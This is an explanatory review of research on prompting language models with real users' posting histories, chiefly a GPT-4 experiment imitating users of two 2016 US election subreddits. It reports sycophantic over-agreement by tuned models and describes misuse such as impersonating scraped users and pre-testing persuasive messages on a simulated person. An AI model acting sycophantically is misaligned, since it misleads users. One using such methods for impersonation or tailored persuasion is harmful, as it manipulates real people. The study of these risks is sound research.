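# Prompting language models with real user histories: effects on generated text and the risk of personalised persuasion

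## What it means to prompt a model with a person's past posts

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and works out how probable each possible next word is. Prompting a model with a person's past posts means copying things that person wrote on Reddit, X or another site into the prompt, before the instructions for the task. The task is usually to write either a comment that the person might have written or a message for the person to read.

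Social scientists have adopted the first use, hoping that simulated people can stand in for survey respondents or members of an online community. The second is now a common product feature. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory systems that keep information about a user between sessions. Both uses can be abused. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) warns of convincing impersonations built from scraped posting histories and of disinformation tailored to a particular audience.

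### How a prompt changes the output

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely word. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt produces the same text each time.

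A whole comment is a long run of such draws. Call the comment y. If the prompt holds a discussion thread and a user's history, then

y ~ P(y | thread, history)

where "~" means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". The probability of the comment is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed given the thread, the history and the words so far. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), a study of how models use examples, has the same formula with solved problems where the history stands here. Take the history out and the distribution becomes P(y | thread). To ask what a history does to the text is to ask how these two distributions differ.

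Jurafsky and Martin point out that adding a history to the prompt changes only the context and the resulting activity in the network, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. This is usually called in-context learning. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain that it is possible because models are trained to continue sequences, so examples at the start of a sequence shape what comes after them. The training documents include conversations from web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next comment in such a conversation requires modelling the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. A person's past posts provide evidence of those goals and styles.

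Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning without training* that the mechanisms behind this are largely unknown, but they offer a partial account. These models are built from a repeating block, and they show that running the block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small adjustment to some of its weights. On this account, a history acts like a small amount of retraining that lasts only while the history is in the prompt.

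There are two reasons not to expect too much from prompting a model with a person's past posts. Jurafsky and Martin observe that examples in a prompt seem mainly to show the model the task and the format, and that even examples with wrong answers can improve performance. A user's history might likewise show the model that Reddit comments are short and sarcastic, but reveal little about that particular user. Also, the chat models in common use have had a second round of training, which rewards helpful and accurate answers and discourages harmful ones. That training may make it harder for the model to imitate a user who is rude or deliberately difficult.

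### Writing as someone and writing to someone

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research by whose persona is in the prompt. In role-playing, the model is given a persona and writes as that character. In personalisation, the persona is the user's, and the model adapts its answers to that user. Imitating a real person from their past posts is role-playing. Writing a message to influence a particular reader is a form of personalisation, although Tseng and colleagues have in mind meeting the user's needs rather than a propagandist's.

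The same posts can be used to imitate Anna or to persuade her, but a model that writes convincingly as Anna does not necessarily have the information needed to persuade her. Her refusal to use capital letters helps a great deal in imitating her but not in changing her mind about tariffs, and the consideration that would change her mind may never have come up in her posts. Even a perfect imitation of Anna on tariffs would mostly repeat what she already thinks. Researchers can check an imitation against what Anna wrote, but to test persuasion they have to measure whether her opinion moved, and whether it moved further than it would have after a generic message written without any information about her.

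There is one serious way that imitating Anna could help someone persuade her. If a model predicted her replies accurately, they could try a hundred messages on the simulated Anna and send the most successful one to the real Anna. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) works on a related problem, predicting how persuasive a text will be for a particular reader from that reader's history. But this approach only works if the model correctly predicts how Anna responds to arguments against her own view, which is a narrower and probably harder task than sounding like her. Even then, a friendly reply doesn't show that she has changed her mind, so good imitation is a reason to test persuasion directly but can't replace that test.

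### What goes into the prompt

"The user's history" can refer to several kinds of input, which are used to study different questions. A real history contains posts or comments that an actual user wrote. A custom history contains posts that an experimenter invented to give the imitated user a chosen stance (for, neutral towards or against a candidate or party). A written profile describes the person's age, views or style, and can replace the posts or accompany them. The no-history condition is the baseline, and uses the same prompt without any user history.

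With a real history, the researcher can compare the output with what the person went on to write, but it is hard to isolate which feature of the history changed the output. If the generated comments turn more favourable to a candidate, the cause could be the user's politics, the user's cheerful tone or the longer prompt. A custom history, written for an invented person, gives much better control over stance, since the experimenter can keep the situation fixed and swap a supporter's post for an opponent's. However, an invented person has no real comment to compare with the output, so the experimenter can measure how much the output changes but not whether it gets closer to what a real person would write.

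Schwager and colleagues call a written profile explicit conditioning and a history implicit conditioning. A profile might state that the user is a conservative voter, whereas a model given a history has to infer this from what the user wrote and what they were replying to. Profiles are compact and reusable, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out, but the person or model that writes one has already decided what matters about the user. Some options fall between a profile and a full history. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised models, compares putting the entire history in the prompt with adding a summary of it or only the snippets that share words or meaning with the current request.

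In the no-history condition, the prompt still includes the thread, and a thread full of one candidate's supporters gives plenty of information about what the next comment will probably be. The baseline therefore shows what the model generates from the thread alone, not what an average person would have written.

### Three meanings of "constraint"

In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) compare real and invented Reddit histories and write that information in the prompt "further constrains the generated comments". This could mean that the comments vary less, that they lean a different way, or that they come closer to what the imitated user would write. A small invented example shows how easily one of these can be true without the others.

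Suppose a model is asked to write a comment about a candidate, and its output has the following stance probabilities with and without a user's history in the prompt.

| | For | Neutral | Against | Entropy | Average stance | Surprise if the real author was against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.37 bits | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| With history | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 bits | +0.75 | 4.32 bits |

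Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the three stances, measures how varied the outputs are. It is zero when one stance is certain and reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. The average stance, with "for" counted as +1 and "against" as −1, measures steering. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the real author's stance, so a lower value means a better match.

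The history has narrowed the output and made comments supporting the candidate more likely. Suppose the real author had stopped supporting the candidate and written a comment opposing them. The output would then be less faithful to the author, because the history has cut the chance that the model generates an opposing comment from one in five to one in twenty.

Narrowing and steering can also occur separately. A history that changed the probabilities to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 would cut the entropy to 0.57 bits but leave the average stance at zero. One that changed them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would shift the average to +0.4 but leave the entropy unchanged.

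Adding a person's history to the prompt cannot make a model's predictions worse on average if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose people with this sort of history write "for" comments 80% of the time, neutral ones 15% and hostile ones 5%, as the model predicts. Its average surprise is then 0.88 bits with the history and 2.08 bits without. The author who switched sides is a one-in-twenty case, and proves little about histories in general. But suppose such people in fact write 30% for, 40% neutral and 30% against, perhaps because even keen supporters spend a lot of their time grumbling. The average surprise is then 2.49 bits with the history and 1.69 without, because the history has made the model overconfident, and the imitation is worse overall. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the generated text with what people really wrote.

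Histories could make each simulated person more predictable while making the simulated crowd more varied. A second user's history might produce the mirror image of the first, 0.05 for and 0.8 against. Each user's output would then have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Pooling equal numbers of their comments would give a mixture of 0.425, 0.15 and 0.425, with an entropy of 1.46 bits, which is higher than with no history. If the pooled output narrows instead, either the histories are moving different users' comments towards the same position or the model is responding to something that their prompts have in common.

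### Embeddings, cosine distance and fine-tuning

Stance is a single label, and two comments with the same label may have nothing else in common. To compare texts more fully, researchers use a model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers, computed so that similar texts lie close together. The individual numbers usually have no clear meaning, so researchers look at where the embeddings lie relative to one another.

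The usual measure of similarity between two lists of numbers, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|). The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and dividing by |a||b| removes the effect of their lengths. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so it runs from 0, for lists that point the same way, to 2, for lists that point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example in which each list counts how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer". "Information" and "digital" have a cosine of 0.996 and so a distance of 0.004, while "information" and "cherry" have a cosine of 0.018 and a distance of 0.982.

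Embedding distances among the generated comments measure their range, and the distance from each generated comment to the real one measures its closeness. The generated comments can be close to each other but far from anything the user wrote. But embeddings are a poor guide to stance. A comment praising a candidate and a comment attacking the same candidate share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may well be close. A person or a model therefore needs to classify stance separately.

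Fine-tuning is the main alternative to changing the prompt. It means training an existing model further on examples of the task, here threads paired with the comments that real users left under them. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's weights. The training adjusts them to reduce surprise at each next word of the real comment, the same quantity as in the last column of the table but calculated for words instead of stances. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model directly to match what people wrote, whereas a history in the prompt helps only as far as earlier training has made the model able to use one. Some of the gain may be superficial, because matching the length and slang of a typical comment can reduce surprise a good deal. A model fine-tuned on thousands of users still needs a history or a profile to tell one of them from another, so researchers often combine the two methods.

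## Real and invented histories compared: the 2016 Reddit experiment

Cirulli and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same Reddit discussion threads with real user histories, custom histories and no history. The threads came from the 2016 US presidential election between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could pass as an existing member of a political community, and whether someone could use it to strengthen or weaken support for a candidate there. GPT-4 generated support for the community's candidate much more readily than opposition, even when it was imitating an opponent of that candidate.

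### Users, threads and prompts

The researchers used the main subreddit (topic forum) for each candidate's supporters, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, and kept users who had commented in both 2015 and 2016. Each user's 2015 comments served as the real history, and their 2016 comments were the targets for GPT-4 to recreate. The r/The_Donald sample had 387 users and 5,488 target comments, about 14 per user. The r/HillaryClinton sample had a similar number of target comments, 5,220, but from only 100 users, about 52 per user, so the Clinton results depend on far fewer people.

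For each target comment, the researchers rebuilt the conversation from the original post down to the comment just before it. The prompt describes a role-playing game, names the user to simulate, and gives that user's earlier comments along with what each was replying to. The rebuilt conversation comes next, and the model has to write the user's reply.

Near the top, the prompt tells the model to reply to the last comment "as its author would", but "its author" could mean the person who wrote that comment. That person would presumably agree with their own comment, so any effect of the ambiguity would be towards agreement. The effect may have been small, because later lines name the right user.

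The four conditions differed only in the history: none, all the comments the user had made in that subreddit in 2015, a custom history supporting the subreddit's candidate, or one attacking that candidate. The researchers ran each condition five times with gpt-4-turbo at temperature 0.

Each custom history was a single invented comment of about fifty words, plus the comment it replied to, and was the same for every user in the subreddit. The pro-Clinton comment praises her decades of work on women's rights and healthcare, while the anti-Clinton one lists scandals, dishonesty and failed policies. The pro-Trump comment credits him with a strong economy and secure borders, and the anti-Trump one accuses him of spreading lies and feeding his own ego.

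### Stance

The researchers also used GPT-4 to label each generated text as for, neutral towards or against the subreddit's candidate. They labelled the real histories and the real target comments in the same way.

| | r/The_Donald | r/HillaryClinton |
|---|---|---|
| Real histories labelled against the candidate | 22.3% | 11.0% |
| Comments against the candidate, no history | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Comments against the candidate, real history | almost none | almost none |
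| Comments for the candidate, custom pro-candidate history | over half | over half |
| Comments against the candidate, custom anti-candidate history | under 30% | under 30% |

Comments generated without a history were mostly neutral, leaning slightly towards the candidate. Real histories raised the share of supportive comments in both subreddits, and dissent almost disappeared. Dissent was already very rare, so its decline is less striking than the fact that adding a sizeable minority of hostile histories did not increase it.

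The 22.3% share of hostile histories in r/The_Donald does not imply that 22.3% of the generated comments there should be hostile. A history's label sums up a year of comments, and a user labelled anti-Trump may have spent most of that year talking about other things. The real target comments are a better standard, and most of those were neutral about Trump. Much of GPT-4's neutral output was therefore realistic, and a model that turned every opponent's history into an attack would have produced less realistic comments.

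Better evidence comes from comparing users with different kinds of real history. In the supplement, Cirulli and colleagues sort the generated comments by the label on the user's history. Supportive histories led to more supportive comments than neutral histories, but hostile histories tended not to produce hostile comments. Differences between real and invented text can't explain this pattern, because all the histories compared were real. The authors conclude in the main text that a history's stance had little influence on the output, but the breakdown suggests supportive histories had some influence and hostile ones hardly any.

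Generating replies at temperature 0 could have hidden some dissent. If a user's most likely reply is neutral and a hostile one is a close second, the hostile one never appears. The five runs should also have been nearly identical, so averaging them adds little information. The researchers repeated the real-history condition at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 and found no major differences, so temperature probably doesn't explain the missing dissent there. They did not repeat the custom anti-candidate condition, where a hostile reply was more often among the likely ones.

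The researchers also averaged the labels for each user so that the most prolific commenters would not dominate. Generated users were slightly more supportive of the candidate than real users, especially in r/The_Donald. The exception was the custom anti-candidate history, which moved users further against the candidate in r/The_Donald than in r/HillaryClinton. The researchers saw no strong or systematic partisan bias in these results.

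Other experiments have found a partisan lean. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, ran nearly 150,000 controlled political debates between models and simulated users. The models accepted left-leaning users' arguments more readily than those of right-leaning users, even when both defended the same position. Those models answered as themselves, while GPT-4 wrote as somebody else in the Reddit experiment, so the two results could both be right. The Reddit experiment is also poorly suited to detecting a partisan lean, because the candidate, the community, the users and the wording of the custom history all change together.

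### Sentiment, violence and prompt length

Sentiment is separate from stance, since a comment by a Trump supporter who is angry at the newspapers can be both pro-Trump and negative. Most generated comments were positive or neutral. r/The_Donald had more negative posts and histories, and its generated comments were also more negative in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, which used the custom anti-candidate history, negative comments were more common in r/HillaryClinton.

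Cirulli and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. It is especially odd because the same condition moved users' stance further in r/The_Donald. The cause may be the wording of the comments. The anti-Clinton comment is a string of accusations, whereas the anti-Trump comment also appeals to unity and progress, and GPT-4 may have copied this more uplifting tone when opposing Trump.

The sentiment of the original post carried over into the generated comments in both subreddits. The sentiment of the user's history made a clear difference only in r/The_Donald. In r/HillaryClinton, GPT-4 generated mostly positive comments regardless of the history's sentiment.

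Violent language appeared in about 1% of comments or less in every condition. The authors expected this because OpenAI had trained the model to avoid such content, and other studies have found a similar gap between generated and real text. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from nine models with real ones on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Toxicity was among the features that best separated the two for nearly every model. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics* (2025) found that simulated posts about the 2022 Italian election varied less in tone and toxicity than real ones.

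Longer prompts produced slightly more support for the candidate, particularly in r/HillaryClinton. The cause may be the content rather than the length, because a longer prompt usually contains more comments by the candidate's supporters. Padding some prompts with irrelevant text would show whether length matters on its own.

### Why one invented comment did more than a year of real ones

A single invented comment produced far more dissent than the hostile real histories did. The real histories were usually longer and more varied, and included many comments with no clear stance, whereas the custom history was short and entirely about the candidate. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that GPT-4 responds more strongly to invented text than to real text.

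Intensity alone could account for much of the difference. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) built profiles from real respondents' answers to a US election survey. The full profiles included lines saying whom the person loved and hated, which party they belonged to and how they had voted. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then answered questions as each person. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between its ratings of the person's own party and the opposing party was 15 points wider than in the real survey. Removing the lines about love and hate brought the gap back to the survey's level.

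Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, whereas a model treats every line of a profile as an instruction to act on. This problem is worse with the custom histories on Reddit, because the model has no other information about the user than their feelings about the candidate. Adding a line about loving or hating soccer to the profiles did not reduce the polarisation, which suggests that a little unrelated material isn't enough to dilute a strong political statement, though a year of unrelated comments might be. Real posts can also cause exaggeration, as they did in work on the 2024 election, where they made imitations of X users more extreme.

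Most of the invented comments also don't fit the threads, which date from 2016, before Trump had held office. The pro-Trump comment asks for him "back" and praises the economy under him, and the anti-Trump comment complains about his time in office. The pro-Clinton comment says she should have been president "in the first place", as if she had already lost. Only the anti-Clinton comment would make sense in 2016. GPT-4 may have handled this mismatch by ignoring part of the history or by writing about events that hadn't happened yet, but the published results don't show whether it did either.

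A fairer comparison would match one strongly partisan comment from each real user with an invented comment of the same length, date and intensity. The researchers could also have invented a whole year of comments, most of them mundane. The experiment shows that a short partisan statement can steer GPT-4 more than a long mixed history, but it doesn't show whether it matters that a real person wrote the history.

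### Why support came more easily than dissent

The comparison between the two custom histories is fairer, because both are invented and about equally long and strongly worded. It still isn't entirely fair, because the threads come from the candidate's own supporters, so a pro-candidate history agrees with the rest of the prompt while an anti-candidate history contradicts it.

A model that predicts comments well should take both the thread and the history into account. Bayes' rule shows how they combine. The odds of a hostile comment, meaning its probability divided by the probability of any other comment, are

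odds(against | thread, history) = odds(against | thread) × P(history | against, thread) / P(history | not against, thread)

The last fraction measures how strongly the history points to a hostile comment. In r/The_Donald, the no-history condition gave 1.8% hostile comments, or odds of about 1 to 55. If the anti-Trump history had raised this to 25%, or 1 to 3, it would have multiplied the odds by about 18. If the pro-Trump history had raised the share of supportive comments from 15% to 55%, it would have multiplied the odds of a supportive comment by only about 7. Apart from the 1.8%, these figures are made up, but they show that the anti-candidate history could have had the stronger effect and still produced fewer comments of the intended kind, because it started from a much lower rate.

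Other evidence suggests that the thread itself strongly affects the stance a model attributes to a user. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, had a model infer Reddit users' views of AI systems such as DeepSeek and Claude from the surrounding discussion. It matched the stance in the users' actual messages 78% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the last message from another person. Adding arguments in favour of the AI system moved the inferred stance by an average of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to +1, while paraphrasing the message moved it by only −0.04. If GPT-4 behaves similarly, a supporter's comment just before the target would shift the imitated user's stance towards support.

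The custom histories may have made this worse. In the invented anti-Trump comment, the user replies to someone who wants to move past anger and division, and agrees with them by attacking Trump. The invented anti-Clinton comment replies to someone who calls for an experienced and compassionate leader without mentioning Clinton. The histories therefore gave GPT-4 an example of a user opposing the candidate, but no example of that user arguing with one of the candidate's supporters, which is what the task required.

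Cirulli and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that OpenAI designed GPT-4 to be a helpful assistant, which makes it less likely to disagree. People who build simulated communities often describe chat models this way. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a tendency towards politeness and consensus, and *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) notes that commercial models often avoid giving opinions on controversial topics. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read Reddit-style conversations generated by Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o often remarked that the AI users agreed with each other too much.

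None of that shows that training is the cause. Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning, the second round of training that chat models go through, helps test this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, looking at attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information forward from earlier text. The ten strongest early heads involved in agreeing with a user's opinion had an average effect of 0.051 in the original model and 0.116 in the tuned one, so the tendency to agree existed before tuning, and tuning more than doubled the effect of these heads. Pagan and colleagues found that replies from untuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were harder to tell from real ones than those from tuned models, although this measures realism in general, not willingness to disagree.

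The strongest support comes from Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*. They recorded 2,788 people discussing controversial topics in groups of four, and then had models play the same people. Among the real participants, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group, on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 over the discussion. When the tuned Llama-3.1-8B played them, it fell by 0.34, so the simulated groups moved much closer to agreement. Fine-tuning the model on what the real participants had written removed this excess agreement, reducing the fall to 0.06, slightly less than the human figure.

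Another explanation, offered in the paper as speculation, is that dissent takes the model more effort because it has to come up with a contrary opinion. That effort can't be computational, because GPT-4 does much the same work for each token whether it agrees or disagrees. More plausibly, dissent is harder because it needs arguments that the thread doesn't contain, while agreement can reuse material that is already there. This fits the longer sentences in the custom anti-candidate condition, which averaged 21.3 tokens against 17.0 in the pro-candidate condition in r/The_Donald, and 19.7 against 18.4 in r/HillaryClinton. But the invented anti-Trump comment also has slightly longer sentences than the pro-Trump one, and GPT-4 may have copied their length. Chuang and colleagues found that a fairly small model stopped over-agreeing once it had been trained on ordinary people's messages, which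 counts against difficulty as the main cause.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was reluctant to contradict the community or to attack a politician, because dissent in this experiment always involved both. Putting the anti-Trump history into r/HillaryClinton threads would separate them, since attacking Trump there means agreeing with the community. Results from the profiles built by Michailidis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini, at least, isn't reluctant to attack opponents. With the full profiles, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican described Democrats the same way. However, they were answering a questionnaire, with no supporters of the other side to contradict.

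### What the grading may have missed

GPT-4 graded each comment without seeing the thread. A reply such as "good luck with that" under a plan to win Ohio is plainly hostile in context, but GPT-4 would probably label it neutral because it doesn't mention either candidate. Real users write many such short replies, so the real target comments may have been less neutral than GPT-4 labelled them.

The grading prompt also contained one worked example, a crude insult aimed at the candidate and labelled as against, negative and violent. The researchers chose something offensive so that GPT-4 would keep grading offensive comments. With no milder example of opposition, GPT-4 may have marked polite criticism as neutral, and polite criticism is the kind of dissent that a model trained to be pleasant is most likely to write.

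Cirulli and colleagues don't report checking these labels against human judgements. Elbouanani and colleagues also used models as graders, but they had people label 100 responses for stance and found that the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score of 91 out of 100. A similar check on a few hundred Reddit comments, with the threads visible, would have shown whether GPT-4 was failing to generate dissent or failing to recognise it. The gap between supportive and hostile comments is large enough that grading errors probably don't explain all of it, but they could easily change its size.

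### Later models

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists gpt-4-turbo for shutdown in 2026, so anyone who repeats the experiment will probably have to use a different model. Newer models rarely refuse one-sided political requests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives refusal rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10% for Grok 4.3. However, these models added caveats or counterarguments in 30% to 42% of cases, which could make a hostile comment less hostile.

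Their arguments for a policy may still be better than their arguments against it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 all changed people's opinions substantially more when supporting a policy than when opposing it. But supporting a policy also meant taking the Democratic position, so the difference could come from a political lean in the models or from participants being easier to move in that direction.

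Giving a model an identity doesn't seem to stop a user's views from influencing it. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested thirteen models on political dilemmas and gave five of them political personas. The personas changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far a user's stated opinion moved them. The custom anti-candidate condition on Reddit may have worked in a similar way: the invented comment may have shifted the model's starting position, and the supporters in the thread may have moved it back.

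When the newest models simulate users, they often disagree more than real people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang had models write the user's next message and compared how often the real and simulated users pushed back.

| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
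|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude figures come from about 200 conversations, in which real users pushed back at close to the rates shown. Only Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the three Claude models, pushed back less than the users did. These conversations were with an assistant and mostly weren't about elections, so they don't show that GPT-6 would disagree freely in r/The_Donald. But they do suggest that over-agreement isn't a fixed property of language models.

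Disagreeing more did not make Luna better at imitating real users. Real users pushed back mainly when the assistant challenged them, while Luna pushed back mainly when the assistant was wrong, as judged by another model. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if the claim was judged correct and 58% of the time if it was judged incorrect. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever really falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken. A model like this might struggle to imitate a committed supporter of either candidate who believed something false.

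Huang also tried prompts containing real messages from other users in similar situations. These lowered Luna's overall rate of pushback to about 24%, closer to the real users' level, but Luna still pushed back at almost the same rate after challenges as after endorsements. Randomly chosen real messages worked just as well. In Huang's words, the examples "teach how users talk, not when they push back." The imitated user's own past messages might work better, but Huang did not test them.

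## How histories narrowed the text, and whether it passed for the users' own

To compare GPT-4's comments with the users' real ones, Cirulli and colleagues converted each comment into an embedding of 1,536 numbers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. The real comments formed one group and the generated comments another. Within the generated group, comments from the same type of prompt sat together, except that those generated without a history were scattered across the whole region. Based on this pattern, the researchers claim that a history constrains the output, in the sense that it narrows the range of the text.

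There is strong evidence that real and generated comments differ, but much weaker evidence that histories narrowed the text. Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from the custom histories, where the narrowing has a trivial explanation.

### What the map can show

The researchers made the map with t-SNE, a method for drawing points that have many dimensions on a flat page. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain, it starts by turning distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours. For points i and j at distance d(i,j),

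p(j | i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points other than i, and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i reaches. The program computes similar probabilities from the positions on the page, and moves the points around until the two sets match as well as possible. It picks σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours.

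This makes t-SNE a poor guide to how varied a group is, though it is good at showing which comments are close neighbours. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows two groups of points that t-SNE plotted at about the same size, although one was ten times as dispersed as the other.

The gaps between groups on a t-SNE map can mislead too. Bergam and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels out. For example, if the squared distance is 1 between comments in the same group and 2 between comments in different groups, comments in different groups are 41% farther apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance reduces that difference to 0.5%, but t-SNE draws the same map.

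The comments generated without a user history are scattered across the map, so they have close neighbours among the comments from every other type of prompt. This is some evidence that they cover a wide range, but the map can't show how much wider it is than the range of the other comments.

### Distances and the classifier

The supplement has better evidence, because it uses the original 1,536-number embeddings. Cirulli and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each user's comments within each condition, then calculated the cosine distances between conditions. On average, the real users' embeddings were farthest from those of the other conditions.

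They then trained a linear support vector classifier, which separates classes with flat boundaries, to sort these averages into five classes. They used 80% of the averages for training and the other 20% for testing, and repeated this ten times. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of items given a label that belong to that class) with recall (the share of items in a class that get its label). A perfect score is 1.

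| Source of the comments | r/The_Donald | r/HillaryClinton |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4, no history | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, real history | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, custom pro-candidate history | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, custom anti-candidate history | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Average accuracy over all five | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Topic can't explain the result, because a user's five versions all reply to the same threads.

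The classifier was least accurate on the real-history output. Real histories differ from one another, so the text generated from them shares fewer features than text generated from a custom history. But the real-history output did not pass as human, because the classifier confused it with other generated text and hardly ever with real comments. In r/HillaryClinton, the classifier never mistook a generated user for a real one.

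The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the classifier was given averages of about 14 comments per user in r/The_Donald and 52 in r/HillaryClinton, and classifying accounts is much easier than classifying single comments. Second, some of the differences could be superficial. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had models imitate Reddit and Telegram users, and found a link rate of 4.2% in the real messages and 0.6% in the generated ones. They told the models to match the length of the real message, and they replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the user habitually used them. Cirulli and colleagues don't report any such precautions.

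### Did the histories narrow the output?

The supplement's most direct measure of narrowing is how similar the generated users in a condition are to each other, and those generated from the custom histories were the most similar. But every prompt in a custom-history condition contained the same invented comment, and repeating one paragraph across hundreds of prompts would probably make the outputs more alike whatever the paragraph was about. Giving each user a different invented comment with the same stance would show whether a partisan identity narrows the text by itself.

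Real histories avoid this problem, but the researchers' evidence for them comes mainly from the map. Vocabulary may be further evidence. The number of distinct words divided by the total number of words fell from 0.61 without a history to 0.56 with a real one in r/The_Donald, and from 0.49 to 0.42 in r/HillaryClinton. However, this ratio also falls as texts get longer, and GPT-4 wrote longer sentences when it had a real history, so it may have written longer comments too.

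None of this shows whether a history narrows what GPT-4 would write for one particular user. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0, so its replies to the same prompt would barely vary. Testing this would require generating many replies per user at a higher temperature, with and without the history.

### Did the output resemble the right user?

Cirulli and colleagues also checked whether each generated user was closer to the real user it imitated than to other people. They counted how many generated users were more similar to their real counterpart than the average for randomly matched pairs of generated and real users. In a second version, the threshold was the generated user's average similarity to all the real users.

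The real-history and no-history conditions generally had the highest proportions above the threshold. The no-history result is surprising because GPT-4 knew nothing about those users. It probably arose because the generated comments reply to the same threads as the real ones, so someone who mostly comments on polling threads will resemble a generated user who does the same. To show that a history helps, its condition would need a higher proportion than the no-history condition, and these results don't clearly show that.

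The threshold is also low, because roughly half of the users would still be above an average if the generated text contained no trace of them. A harder test would rank all the real users by their similarity to the generated text and measure how often the right one comes first.

Similarities were higher throughout in r/HillaryClinton, among real users as well as generated ones. This may simply be because its users wrote more comments. If two comments from a forum have an average cosine of c, and nobody has a personal style, the averages of n comments each will have a cosine of about

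c / (c + (1 − c)/n)

When c is 0.3, that gives 0.86 for 14 comments and 0.96 for 52. Averaging removes the quirks of individual comments and leaves what the forum's comments have in common.

### Whether people can tell

Cirulli and colleagues write that a person would struggle to tell the real comments from the generated ones, but they only inspected random samples informally. *The Collective Turing Test* reports an experiment on this question. The researchers took real Reddit discussions about subjects such as food, health and sports, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite every comment at about its original length. The models received no personas or user histories, only an instruction to behave like Reddit users.

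The 203 participants saw the human and generated versions of a conversation side by side, knew that exactly one was human, and had to pick it. They were right in 61% of 1,205 judgements, with 66% accuracy when GPT-4o had generated the other version and 56% when Llama 3 had.

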